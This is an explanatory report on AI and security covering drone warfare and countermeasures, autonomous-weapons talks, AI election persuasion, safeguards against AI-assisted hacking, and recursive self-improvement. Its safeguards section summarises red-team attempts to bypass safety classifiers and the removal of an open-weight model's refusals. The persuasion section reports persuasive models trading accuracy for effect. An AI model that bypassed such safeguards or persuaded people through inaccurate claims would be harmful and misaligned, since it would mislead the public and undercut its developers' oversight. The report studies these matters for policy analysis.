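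No-fly software was always a weak defence against organised groups, because people can alter it and drones built from separate parts need not have it. In 2017 DJI used it to block its drones, which Islamic State was using as weapons, from flying in much of Iraq and Syria. Islamic State was also losing its territory that year, so it is hard to know whether the software made any difference.

Since September 2023, American remote identification rules have required most drones to broadcast an identity number, their position and the position of the pilot or take-off point. Police can use the signal to find a hobbyist whose drone strays over a stadium. An attacker can fly a drone that broadcasts nothing, though it will look suspicious if everyone else complies. Congress's auditors found in 2024 that many local police forces knew little about the system, so officers may fail to trace the pilot of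 a drone that obeys the rules.

Import rules are meant to keep drones away from attackers. Nigeria strictly controls imports of civilian drones, yet on 29 January 2026 jihadists attacked an army base in Borno State with several armed drones and ground fighters. The researcher Malik Samuel, cited by La Nouvelle Tribune, says they get drones through their smuggling networks across porous borders. Controls on whole drones can also miss spare parts, which ISWAP reportedly imports commercially and assembles locally, according to APA News' *UN sounds alarm over ISIS expansion and drone use across Africa*.

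Import controls can't easily keep drones from jihadist groups, because the groups need so few. ISWAP's 35 drones are less than 0.002% of the nearly 2 million that Ukraine ordered in a single year, and most of the parts also have peaceful uses. A control that stopped 99% of illegal shipments could still let through enough for a year of attacks. But if Lyammouri and Milnes are right that a shortage of drones is holding these groups back, import controls may be doing some good, and every shipment that customs officers seize prevents some attacks. Strict rules haven't kept every drone out of Nigeria, but we can't tell from that how many more the jihadists would have had without them.

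### Jamming and shooting down drones

Lyammouri and Milnes studied 245 drone incidents in the Sahel between September 2023 and July 2026 and found that defenders used counter-drone systems, such as jammers or interceptors, in only ten. Even at well-funded military bases, defenders used none when drones got through. Because these defences are mostly absent, the Sahel record can't show how well they work.

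Lyammouri and Milnes estimated the effect of better defences with an AI simulation based on the recorded attacks and Ukrainian training data. A system combining detection, jamming and interception cut expected losses by 48% to 89%, depending on the kind of site. Equipment that soldiers carry did much less. Smoke grenades, which are very cheap, reduced casualties by 17% to 25% whatever other equipment a site had. These percentages depend on the simulation's assumptions, including how often a site is attacked, which Lyammouri and Milnes call the largest source of uncertainty.

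Technology is eroding jamming faster than any other defence. Jamming breaks the radio link, so it does little against a drone that steers itself for the last stretch or receives commands through a fibre-optic cable. In the simulation, the combined system stopped about nine in ten ordinary drones but only about half of the fibre-optic ones. Fibre-optic drones need no AI, so jamming would lose effectiveness even if insurgents could not get AI guidance. Defenders will increasingly have to destroy drones physically.

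Shooting down drones with missiles can be very expensive. BISI's *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups* puts the cost of an interceptor missile at about $3 million, as much as 6,000 drones at $500 each. The missile is still worth firing if the drone has an even chance of destroying a $20 million aircraft, because the expected loss is $10 million. But the attacker may be able to send more drones than the defender has missiles. Ukraine now uses interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. At $3,000, an interceptor costs six times as much as a $500 drone instead of 6,000 times, so the defender can afford far more of them.

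Cheaper interceptors still protect only the places that have them. An army can protect a few air bases, but the Sahel's governments have hundreds of small posts and little money, and insurgents can choose to attack the unprotected ones. This favours the attacker even if each system works well.

### Police powers at large events

In the United States, the law used to be as much of an obstacle to stopping drones as the equipment was. Federal law treats drones as aircraft and forbids jamming, so for years only a few federal agencies could lawfully disable one in flight. Local police could look for the pilot but not bring the drone down. In December 2025, about six months before the country co-hosted the football World Cup, Congress extended the power to disable drones to state and local police who complete federal training. The government also gave the host states and the Washington area $250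 million for counter-drone work.

This safeguard can cover a match or a parade, where the police know the time and place in advance and can concentrate their equipment, but not every street. Jamming may also disrupt other radio signals nearby, and a drone that the police bring down may fall on the crowd. Finding the pilot is safer, but officers often do it by tracing the radio link, which doesn't work if the drone flies without one.

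### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years working out the elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Conference president Julien Thöni told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Thöni expects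 the talks to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law prohibits and which it only allows states to regulate.

They can build on a report covering three years of work, which a group of government experts had adopted by consensus in September, according to a United Nations transcript. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, argues that early rules can succeed, and points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted under the same convention before armies used them widely. But blinding lasers are specialised devices with few defenders, whereas armies already badly want AI guidance because it defeats jamming. AI guidance is also largely software added to ordinary drones, so an inspector might be unable to tell which of two identical-looking drones needs a person's approval to attack.

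Supporters of a ban could negotiate their own treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997. Opponents could not block it but could refuse to join. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and several European countries bordering Russia have recently left it.

Terrorists would not obey a treaty, since they already attack civilians in breach of international law. Rules for states can affect them only by limiting the weapons and training they can get. JNIM uses drones it has taken from government forces, so it could also capture autonomous weapons if West African armies bought them. A treaty could ban states from passing such weapons to rebel groups and require them to guard their stocks and control exports. It could also limit training of the kind the FLA says it received from Ukrainians, although a government that already denies giving such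 help might continue to deny it.

Even perfect control of military supplies would leave civilian drones and software available. Consumer drones already contain software that follows a cyclist or a car for filming, and companies sell similar tools for farming and rescue work. No government can keep all of these away from armed groups. The strongest argument for a treaty is therefore its effect on how armies behave. A treaty will do less about the terrorists Suntzu had in mind.

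### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also limit what its customers do with its AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried this with the US military, with which it had signed a contract in 2025 worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military work but asked for assurances that Claude would not control fully autonomous weapons or be used for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, said in February 2026 that current AI was not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

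The government refused any restrictions. It held that elected officials and the law should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier should not have a veto. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for companies that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage or spying. The label shuts a company out of military contracts and pressures other contractors to stop using its products. Within hours of the break, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said the deal ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons too, but the contract language it published allowed all lawful purposes and restricted autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. That policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and does not ban autonomous weapons.

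The government used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Because the rulings concern separate designations, the second can stand despite the first. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling was still in force in mid-November.

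The appeals court's reasoning could weaken developers' safeguards well beyond this contract. A developer can enforce limits on use only if it keeps some control over its model, such as by training it to refuse certain tasks. If that control counts as a danger to national security, a company that wants to sell to the military has a strong reason to give it up. The government also has a serious point, because commanders don't want a system that might stop working in battle because its supplier disapproves.

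Anthropic's limits would have little effect on attack drones like those in Mali or Ukraine. Claude is a large model that runs in data centres, while the software that steers a small drone to its target has to run on the drone. The limits matter more for choosing targets from large amounts of intelligence, or for directing many drones at once. But the Pentagon can get those services from Anthropic's competitors, and an armed group can use an open-weight model without a contract.

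## Propaganda and cyberattacks: what safeguards on AI models prevent

Limits on AI models matter more for propaganda and hacking than for attack drones, because a model can carry out much of a propaganda campaign or cyberattack itself. Forged recordings could discredit an election, and hackers could shut down hospitals or tax offices. An attacker with a capable model still has to complete several steps to destabilise a government, and AI helps much more with some than with others.

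### Making propaganda and getting people to see it

A propagandist has to make the material, get people to see it, change what they believe, and then change enough votes or actions to matter. AI has made the first step cheaper. A campaign ad maker estimates that a scene that once cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026). Covert operators save on staff too. In October 2026, OpenAI reported stopping Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

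Getting people to see the material is harder. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that three China-linked networks on X drew attention mostly from their own accounts. A Russian state-backed operation called Doppelgänger published more than 150,000 posts and boosted them with over 1,000 automated accounts. The Iranians had a better method, which was to reach the readers of real news outlets by getting those outlets to publish their stories.

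Terrorist groups also gain mainly at the first step. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a CSIS brief, Subrahmanian (2026) expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment and planning easier and to strengthen counterterrorism, but not to transform terrorism suddenly. A Hudson Institute paper on Islamic State likewise finds that AI only moderately increases the threat from its more likely uses, such as propaganda, but that it makes the worst cases more severe and that small gains can add up.

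### How far a chatbot can change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on persuasion, which were run in Britain. 76,977 adults each talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them. The average setup moved them 9.4 points further than a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, and by an estimated 26.5 points if they disagreed at the start. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

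The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and the most persuasive setups were often less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to argue with information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point to its persuasive effect.

Opinions of candidates seem harder to move than opinions on policy. Before the 2024 American presidential election, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people talk to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) write in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, and estimate that ordinary political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The Doctor Will See You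 Now, a health news site, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points and the pro-Trump one moved Harris voters by 1.51. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a hidden campaign might be more or less persuasive.

AI can now also persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Across four experiments with 6,923 people, AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 more than the canvassers. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and reply length, it only tied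 with debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect fades.

| Experiment | Shift straight after the conversation | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy issues, UK (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 9.4 points on average | 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect after a month |
| Presidential candidates, US (described by Vargiu and Nai) | 2–3 points | About a third after a month |
| Policy issues, UK (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

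A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before they vote, or keep talking to them.

Persuading people to act is a different task from changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Mobilising supporters could matter more for destabilisation than changing minds, because a violent protest needs some motivated sympathisers, not a majority. But signing a petition takes a minute and carries little risk, so people who sign one at a chatbot's request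 may not be willing to join a violent protest.

All of these researchers paid people to take part, but a real campaign has to find willing listeners. Suppose ten million people vote, and a campaign gets 2% of them to talk to its chatbot. If the conversation changes the votes of 3% of those people, the campaign wins over 6,000 voters. An advertisement that reaches 60% of voters and changes one vote in a thousand wins over just as many. If the conversations take place a month before the election and two-thirds of the effect fades, the chatbot's gain falls to 2,000 votes. Voters may also resent being contacted by AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a survey experiment with 1,800 people each in the US and the UK, examines how voters penalise campaigns for using AI to contact them.

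### What happened in recent elections

The US midterms of 3 November 2026 were the first American elections with AI advertising on a large scale. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-made ads and over $187 million spent on them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, won despite an ad that showed him laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11", and James Talarico, also a Democrat, won despite one that showed him defacing a Bible. US intelligence agencies found that Russia, Iran and others had tried to sway voters, apparently with little effect, and there was no sign that anyone had hacked voting systems or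 altered the count.

This is good evidence that AI ads did not decide who controlled Congress, but they could still have had some effect. The Democrats won by a landslide, as many polls had predicted, so a shift of one point towards the Republicans would be hard to detect. Television ads also don't test conversation, the method that worked best in the experiments. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted by CNA, adds that some foreign operations may not have been discovered.

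Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found only 27 AI-made items that went viral during the 2024 British, French and European Parliament elections, and no evidence that they changed a result.

Romania came closer to political destabilisation in December 2024, when its constitutional court annulled a presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had won the first round with the help of a huge TikTok campaign. Intelligence documents described thousands of coordinated accounts and payments to influencers. The court also mentioned undisclosed use of AI, but fake accounts and paid influencers don't require it, so the same thing could well have happened without AI.

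Some damage would not show up in election results. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims, some of them supported by AI. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher quoted by CNA, worries that fakes let people dismiss real evidence as invented, which slowly erodes trust in institutions.

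### Marks, labels and platform rules

Developers can try to stop propaganda before it is made by training models to refuse to produce it. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracies. But its follow-up tests in October showed that AI models would still make fake election images, Ahmed reports. People can also build a persuasive model that doesn't refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues took an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop and trained a separate program to pick its most persuasive replies, which made the model at least as persuasive as the GPT-4o of August 2024.

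Content marking can help platforms decide what to spread and viewers decide what to believe, though it does not prevent anyone from making a fake. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a developer builds into an image, recording or text and that matching software can detect. Provenance data is a signed record, attached to a file, of how the file was made and edited. China has required both visible labels and hidden marks on AI-made content since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act also includes a marking requirement.

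Marks help only if the developer adds them, they stay in the file and somebody checks for them. Provenance data often gets lost when people copy or upload a file, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the marks out, so a missing mark is no evidence that a picture is real. Identifying AI-made material without marks is also unreliable. Most of the chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even material they had made themselves.

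Visible labels affect whether people believe what they see. About 30 American states have laws on faked material in campaign ads, but some of these laws don't require a label, and no general federal law does. In Salon's *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project blame this patchwork for the many unlabelled ads. IBTimes UK reports that 27% of the 220 AI ads the project had found by 11 October carried a label.

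Even complete labelling might achieve little against written arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Labelling a faked video may do more, because viewers then know that the scene never happened. Warnings also look more promising than labels, because they give people a reason to doubt an argument beyond the fact that a machine wrote it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested short warnings in two studies, with 1,992 and 1,216 participants, and found that they reduced the persuasive effect of a conversation with AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that AI also persuades people less if they think it is politically biased.

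Social media companies can reduce the spread of propaganda by removing networks of fake accounts, limiting automated posting and checking who is paying for an ad. These rules apply whichever model made the material, so they still work against open-weight models. Most operations seem to fail because they don't reach many people, so platform rules are probably the most useful safeguard against propaganda. But they depend on the companies, and Meta and others have been cutting back these safeguards and reducing their safety teams. The US government also scaled back its election protection teams in 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have since set up their own election units. Saifuddin Ahmed thinks it is too early to say whether the safeguards worked in the midterms, partly because researchers depend on the platforms for data. Private messaging apps are even harder to monitor.

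### Refusals and filters against hacking

A hacker has to find a flaw in a system, write code that exploits it, get in, and then steal or break something. Criminals already use AI for several of these steps. In early 2026 the security firm Cisco Talos discovered a Chinese-speaking group that used AI to plan and automate attacks on web servers. Talos judged that this reduced the expertise the group needed. Bengio and colleagues also describe state-associated groups using AI in cyber operations.

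Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding them for refusing. This makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a model sometimes answers when it should not. Many developers therefore add filters, which are separate and usually smaller models. One checks the request before the main model answers, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. Developers can improve these filters without retraining the main model.

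Good filters take experts a long time to defeat. Anthropic had 183 outside testers attack an early set, which blocked questions about chemical and biological weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more, none found a single method that got detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). That version also refused too many harmless requests. Anthropic then opened a less restrictive version to the public, and four of the 339 people who tried to defeat it got through all eight levels of the test, in an estimated 3,700 hours of attempts overall. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that its experts had found ways past the safeguards of every system they tested (*Frontier AI Trends Report*, 2025). But the time they needed to defeat the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more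 than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

Seven hours is enough to put off most amateurs, but not a foreign intelligence service, which could pay for all 3,700 hours at $100 an hour, or $370,000. Questions about hacking are also harder to filter than questions about biological weapons, because attackers and defenders ask many of the same ones. A filter strict enough to stop every attacker would also stop a security engineer, who may need to see a flaw in a hospital's software exploited to know whether it is dangerous.

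### Restricting who can use a model

A developer can avoid some of this problem by checking who is asking. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

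If Epoch AI is right, the restriction kept a dangerous skill from attackers, but defenders may have gained less from their early access than the publicity suggested. Defenders need to find flaws before they can repair them. Their head start also lasted only about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

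Anthropic has kept both arrangements. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on hacking and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. This lets the hospital's security engineer work without giving everyone the same abilities, provided that Anthropic vets applicants well and nobody steals an approved user's account.

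### Open-weight models and removing training data

Filters and access limits work because every request passes through the company's computers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own hardware, without the company's filters or an account the company could close. Refusals are part of the weights, so they come with the download, but the new owner can alter the weights. In 2023 Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the refusals from one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200. A company cannot recall downloaded copies if it later discovers a danger.

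Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after it is downloaded. The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material in this way for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026 and whose weights it published on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

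The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But it cancelled only about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement that Moonshot would otherwise have made, so the company still published a model far better at hacking than its last one. The removal probably had such a limited effect because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming, which customers want the model to be good at.

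Data removal has worked better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material about biological weapons out of the training data of small models. The models resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, but they could still use such information if someone supplied it with the question. Knowledge of dangerous pathogens is easier to separate from the rest of biology than knowledge of how to attack software is from knowledge of how to write it.

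### Repairing the software first

Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws, which helps against attackers using any model. The biggest test so far came in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker take over a web server without a password. The security firms Wiz and Calif and a team at OpenAI found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide*. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) credits the discovery to an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that PHP's maintainers had known of the underlying problem for two years but did not at first think it serious. The organisation that looks after PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

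Technical details leaked on 20 October, and the maintainers shipped emergency fixes the next day, a day earlier than planned. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. According to *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*, on the Czech site Root.cz, the internet company Cloudflare had recorded millions of attempted attacks by 22 October, but security firms had not confirmed that any had succeeded. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes the first confirmed success, which was against a researcher's decoy server. As of 26 October, no one had reported mass exploitation.

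Later reports are less reassuring. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) found that nearly a week after the fixes came out, owners had updated only 11.2 million of the 43.7 million PHP services whose version was known, about a quarter. Updates surged for two days and then fell sharply. The true share may be higher, because some suppliers repair PHP without changing its version number. Amazon had recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before any fix existed. One security firm linked a breach at a European government to PHP2Shell but withdrew the claim. By 4 November Tom's Hardware was writing that the exploit "ravages servers", which goes well beyond the successful attacks that researchers had confirmed in October.

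AI-assisted audits let PHP's maintainers repair a flaw more than a decade old, and the early fixes may well have prevented a disaster. But a fix protects only the servers whose owners install it. Most of the vulnerable servers in Cybernews's count ran PHP 7.4, which had gone four years without an update before this emergency, and older versions got no fix.

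## How a hard take-off would work, and how close AI research is to one

AI that can find an old flaw in PHP can also write and test the software behind AI models. This recursive self-improvement would lead to a hard take-off if the rounds sped up enough.

### From Good to Bostrom

The British mathematician I. J. Good described this process in 1965, in a passage that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

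A better designer makes faster progress only if the next improvement isn't too much harder to find, so the explosion that Good called unquestionable may not happen. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how an explosion might go. Yudkowsky thought a single AI project could start improving its own methods of thinking and pull far ahead of the rest of the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson replied that a capable AI would need many separate innovations, which firms would copy or buy from each other, so the whole economy would speed up together. He thought the economy might eventually double in size every month or so. Their main disagreement was whether one project would leave the others behind.

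In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that an AI's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by recalcitrance (how hard it is to improve). He had no measurements of either quantity. In his model, people supply the effort at first. Once the AI supplies most of it, the effort grows with the AI's intelligence. If recalcitrance stays the same, growth then becomes exponential or faster. If recalcitrance rises more quickly than the effort, growth slows even if the AI does all the work.

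### Whether each doubling comes sooner than the last

Economists have since turned Bostrom's idea into a model whose quantities researchers can try to estimate. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little compute it needs for a given job. When *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Twice as many researchers make discoveries less than twice as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The model therefore multiplies the pace of research by 2 to the power *λ*, where *λ* is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find as the software improves, which divides the pace by 2 to the power *β*.

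Once AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed, the percentage growth rate of *A* is therefore proportional to *A*ᵏ, where *k* = *λ* − *β*. Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4. Doubling *A* makes the researchers 52% more productive but also makes each further gain 32% harder, so *A* grows about 15% faster.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2⁻ᵏ times as long as the one before. If *k* is positive, the doublings get shorter, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, equal to the length of the first doubling divided by 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

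| *k* | Second doubling | First ten doublings together | Growth becomes unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | Just under 24 months | After 24 months |
| 0.2 | 10.4 months | 70 months | After about 93 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 120 months | Never |
| −0.2 | 13.8 months | 242 months | Never |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. When *k* is 1, the last five take only about three weeks, which would be a hard take-off. When *k* is 0.2, each of the ten takes at least three months. When *k* is negative, AI research slows down steadily after AI takes it over.

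Researchers usually estimate the ratio *λ* ÷ *β*, called the return to research, instead of *k*. This is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If it is above 1, *k* is positive. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If *λ* is 0.5, the middle value gives a *k* of about 0.08 and the full range gives values from −0.75 to 0.36, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether *k* is positive.

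How soon growth would become unlimited depends as much on the speed of research when AI takes over as on *k*. With a *k* of 0.08 and a first doubling of 12 months, it would take almost 18 years. But the first doubling may be much shorter. One common estimate is that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, which means that *A* already doubles every seven or eight months. If handing all the research to AI immediately made progress eight times as fast, the first doubling would take about a month and growth would become unlimited after about 17 months. Allowing for both *k* and the initial speed of research, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about 20% that it would produce more than ten.

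*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. That would put *k* at about zero, on the border. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would raise the return to about 2.1.

Better software is only one way AI can speed up its own improvement. AI companies also spend the money their models earn on chips, which they use to make better models. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, model several such loops together. Loops that would each die out alone can together produce a lasting acceleration. But the loops that run through the economy are slower, because chip factories and power stations take time to build.

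### Why growth would stop short of infinity

No real process grows without limit, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field thinks AI will. The equation can describe early growth well and then fail as the software approaches some ceiling. Some parts of the work may have low ceilings. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the code that runs calculations on chips. If it already uses half the chips' capacity, AI can make it at most twice as efficient. Progress could therefore come in a spurt that ends when AI has used up the easy gains.

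Another reason, given by Ord, is that AI improves in rounds, because developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next one. In most models, improvement is continuous. If a round never takes less than a month, at most 24 rounds fit into two years, and each can add only a finite amount. Growth can become unlimited in a finite time only if the rounds keep getting shorter, towards zero. In a 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computers double their speed in two years, the faster computers need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so that their speed becomes infinite after four years. Training runs and chip factories can't speed up like that for ever.

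This rules out infinite growth but not a hard take-off. Software that improves by a third each month becomes about a thousand times better in two years. Ord concludes that a strong enough feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

AI could also become far better at AI research without improving as much at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues call the skills needed to improve algorithms "narrow" and those that matter to the rest of the economy "broad". A narrow take-off might produce systems that are superhuman at programming and mathematics but lack the data to run a factory or a hospital well. It would be less likely to put everyone out of work quickly, but a system superhuman only at programming could still be very dangerous.

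### Whether a shortage of compute would prevent it

AI researchers need to run experiments as well as think. According to one estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for the final training of its models, and the other 90% for experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI supplies a million researchers but no additional chips, most of them may have to wait for compute to run their experiments.

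How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute. Suppose the two have equal weight and the elasticity is 0.5. Research output is then 2*LC* ÷ (*L* + *C*), where *L* is the amount of thinking and *C* the amount of compute. If both start at 1 and compute stays fixed, ten times as much thinking multiplies output by 1.82, and a hundred times as much multiplies it by 1.98. Even unlimited thinking would only double the pace of AI progress, so there would be no runaway growth.

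But these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If the elasticity is 1, a hundred times as much thinking raises output tenfold, and there is no ceiling. If the elasticity is 0.5 but compute has only a tenth of the weight, the ceiling is ten times the original output instead of twice.

The elasticity is hard to measure. Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated it from data on the staff and compute of leading AI companies and got conflicting results. Thinking and compute replaced each other easily in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of the experiments that matter.

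People who doubt the compute objection also argue that good researchers need fewer experiments. If AI gets 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, the effect is the same as having 2.3 times the compute, and the ceiling in the example rises from 2 to 4.6. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. But a trick that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so researchers may need larger experiments as the best models grow.

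Some evidence suggests that thinking can replace compute, at least at today's levels. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, reports a survey of what its researchers would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. This suggests that the agents are worth a good deal of compute now, but we can't infer from it whether a thousand times as many agents would be worth much more.

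### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measure of progress towards automated research is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours. If the trend continued, it would pass a working month in about September 2027 and a working year in autumn 2028.

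Forecasters have had trouble predicting this trend. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. The November figure of 27 hours is close to the January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using much of their compute for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but the November figures show no slowdown so far.

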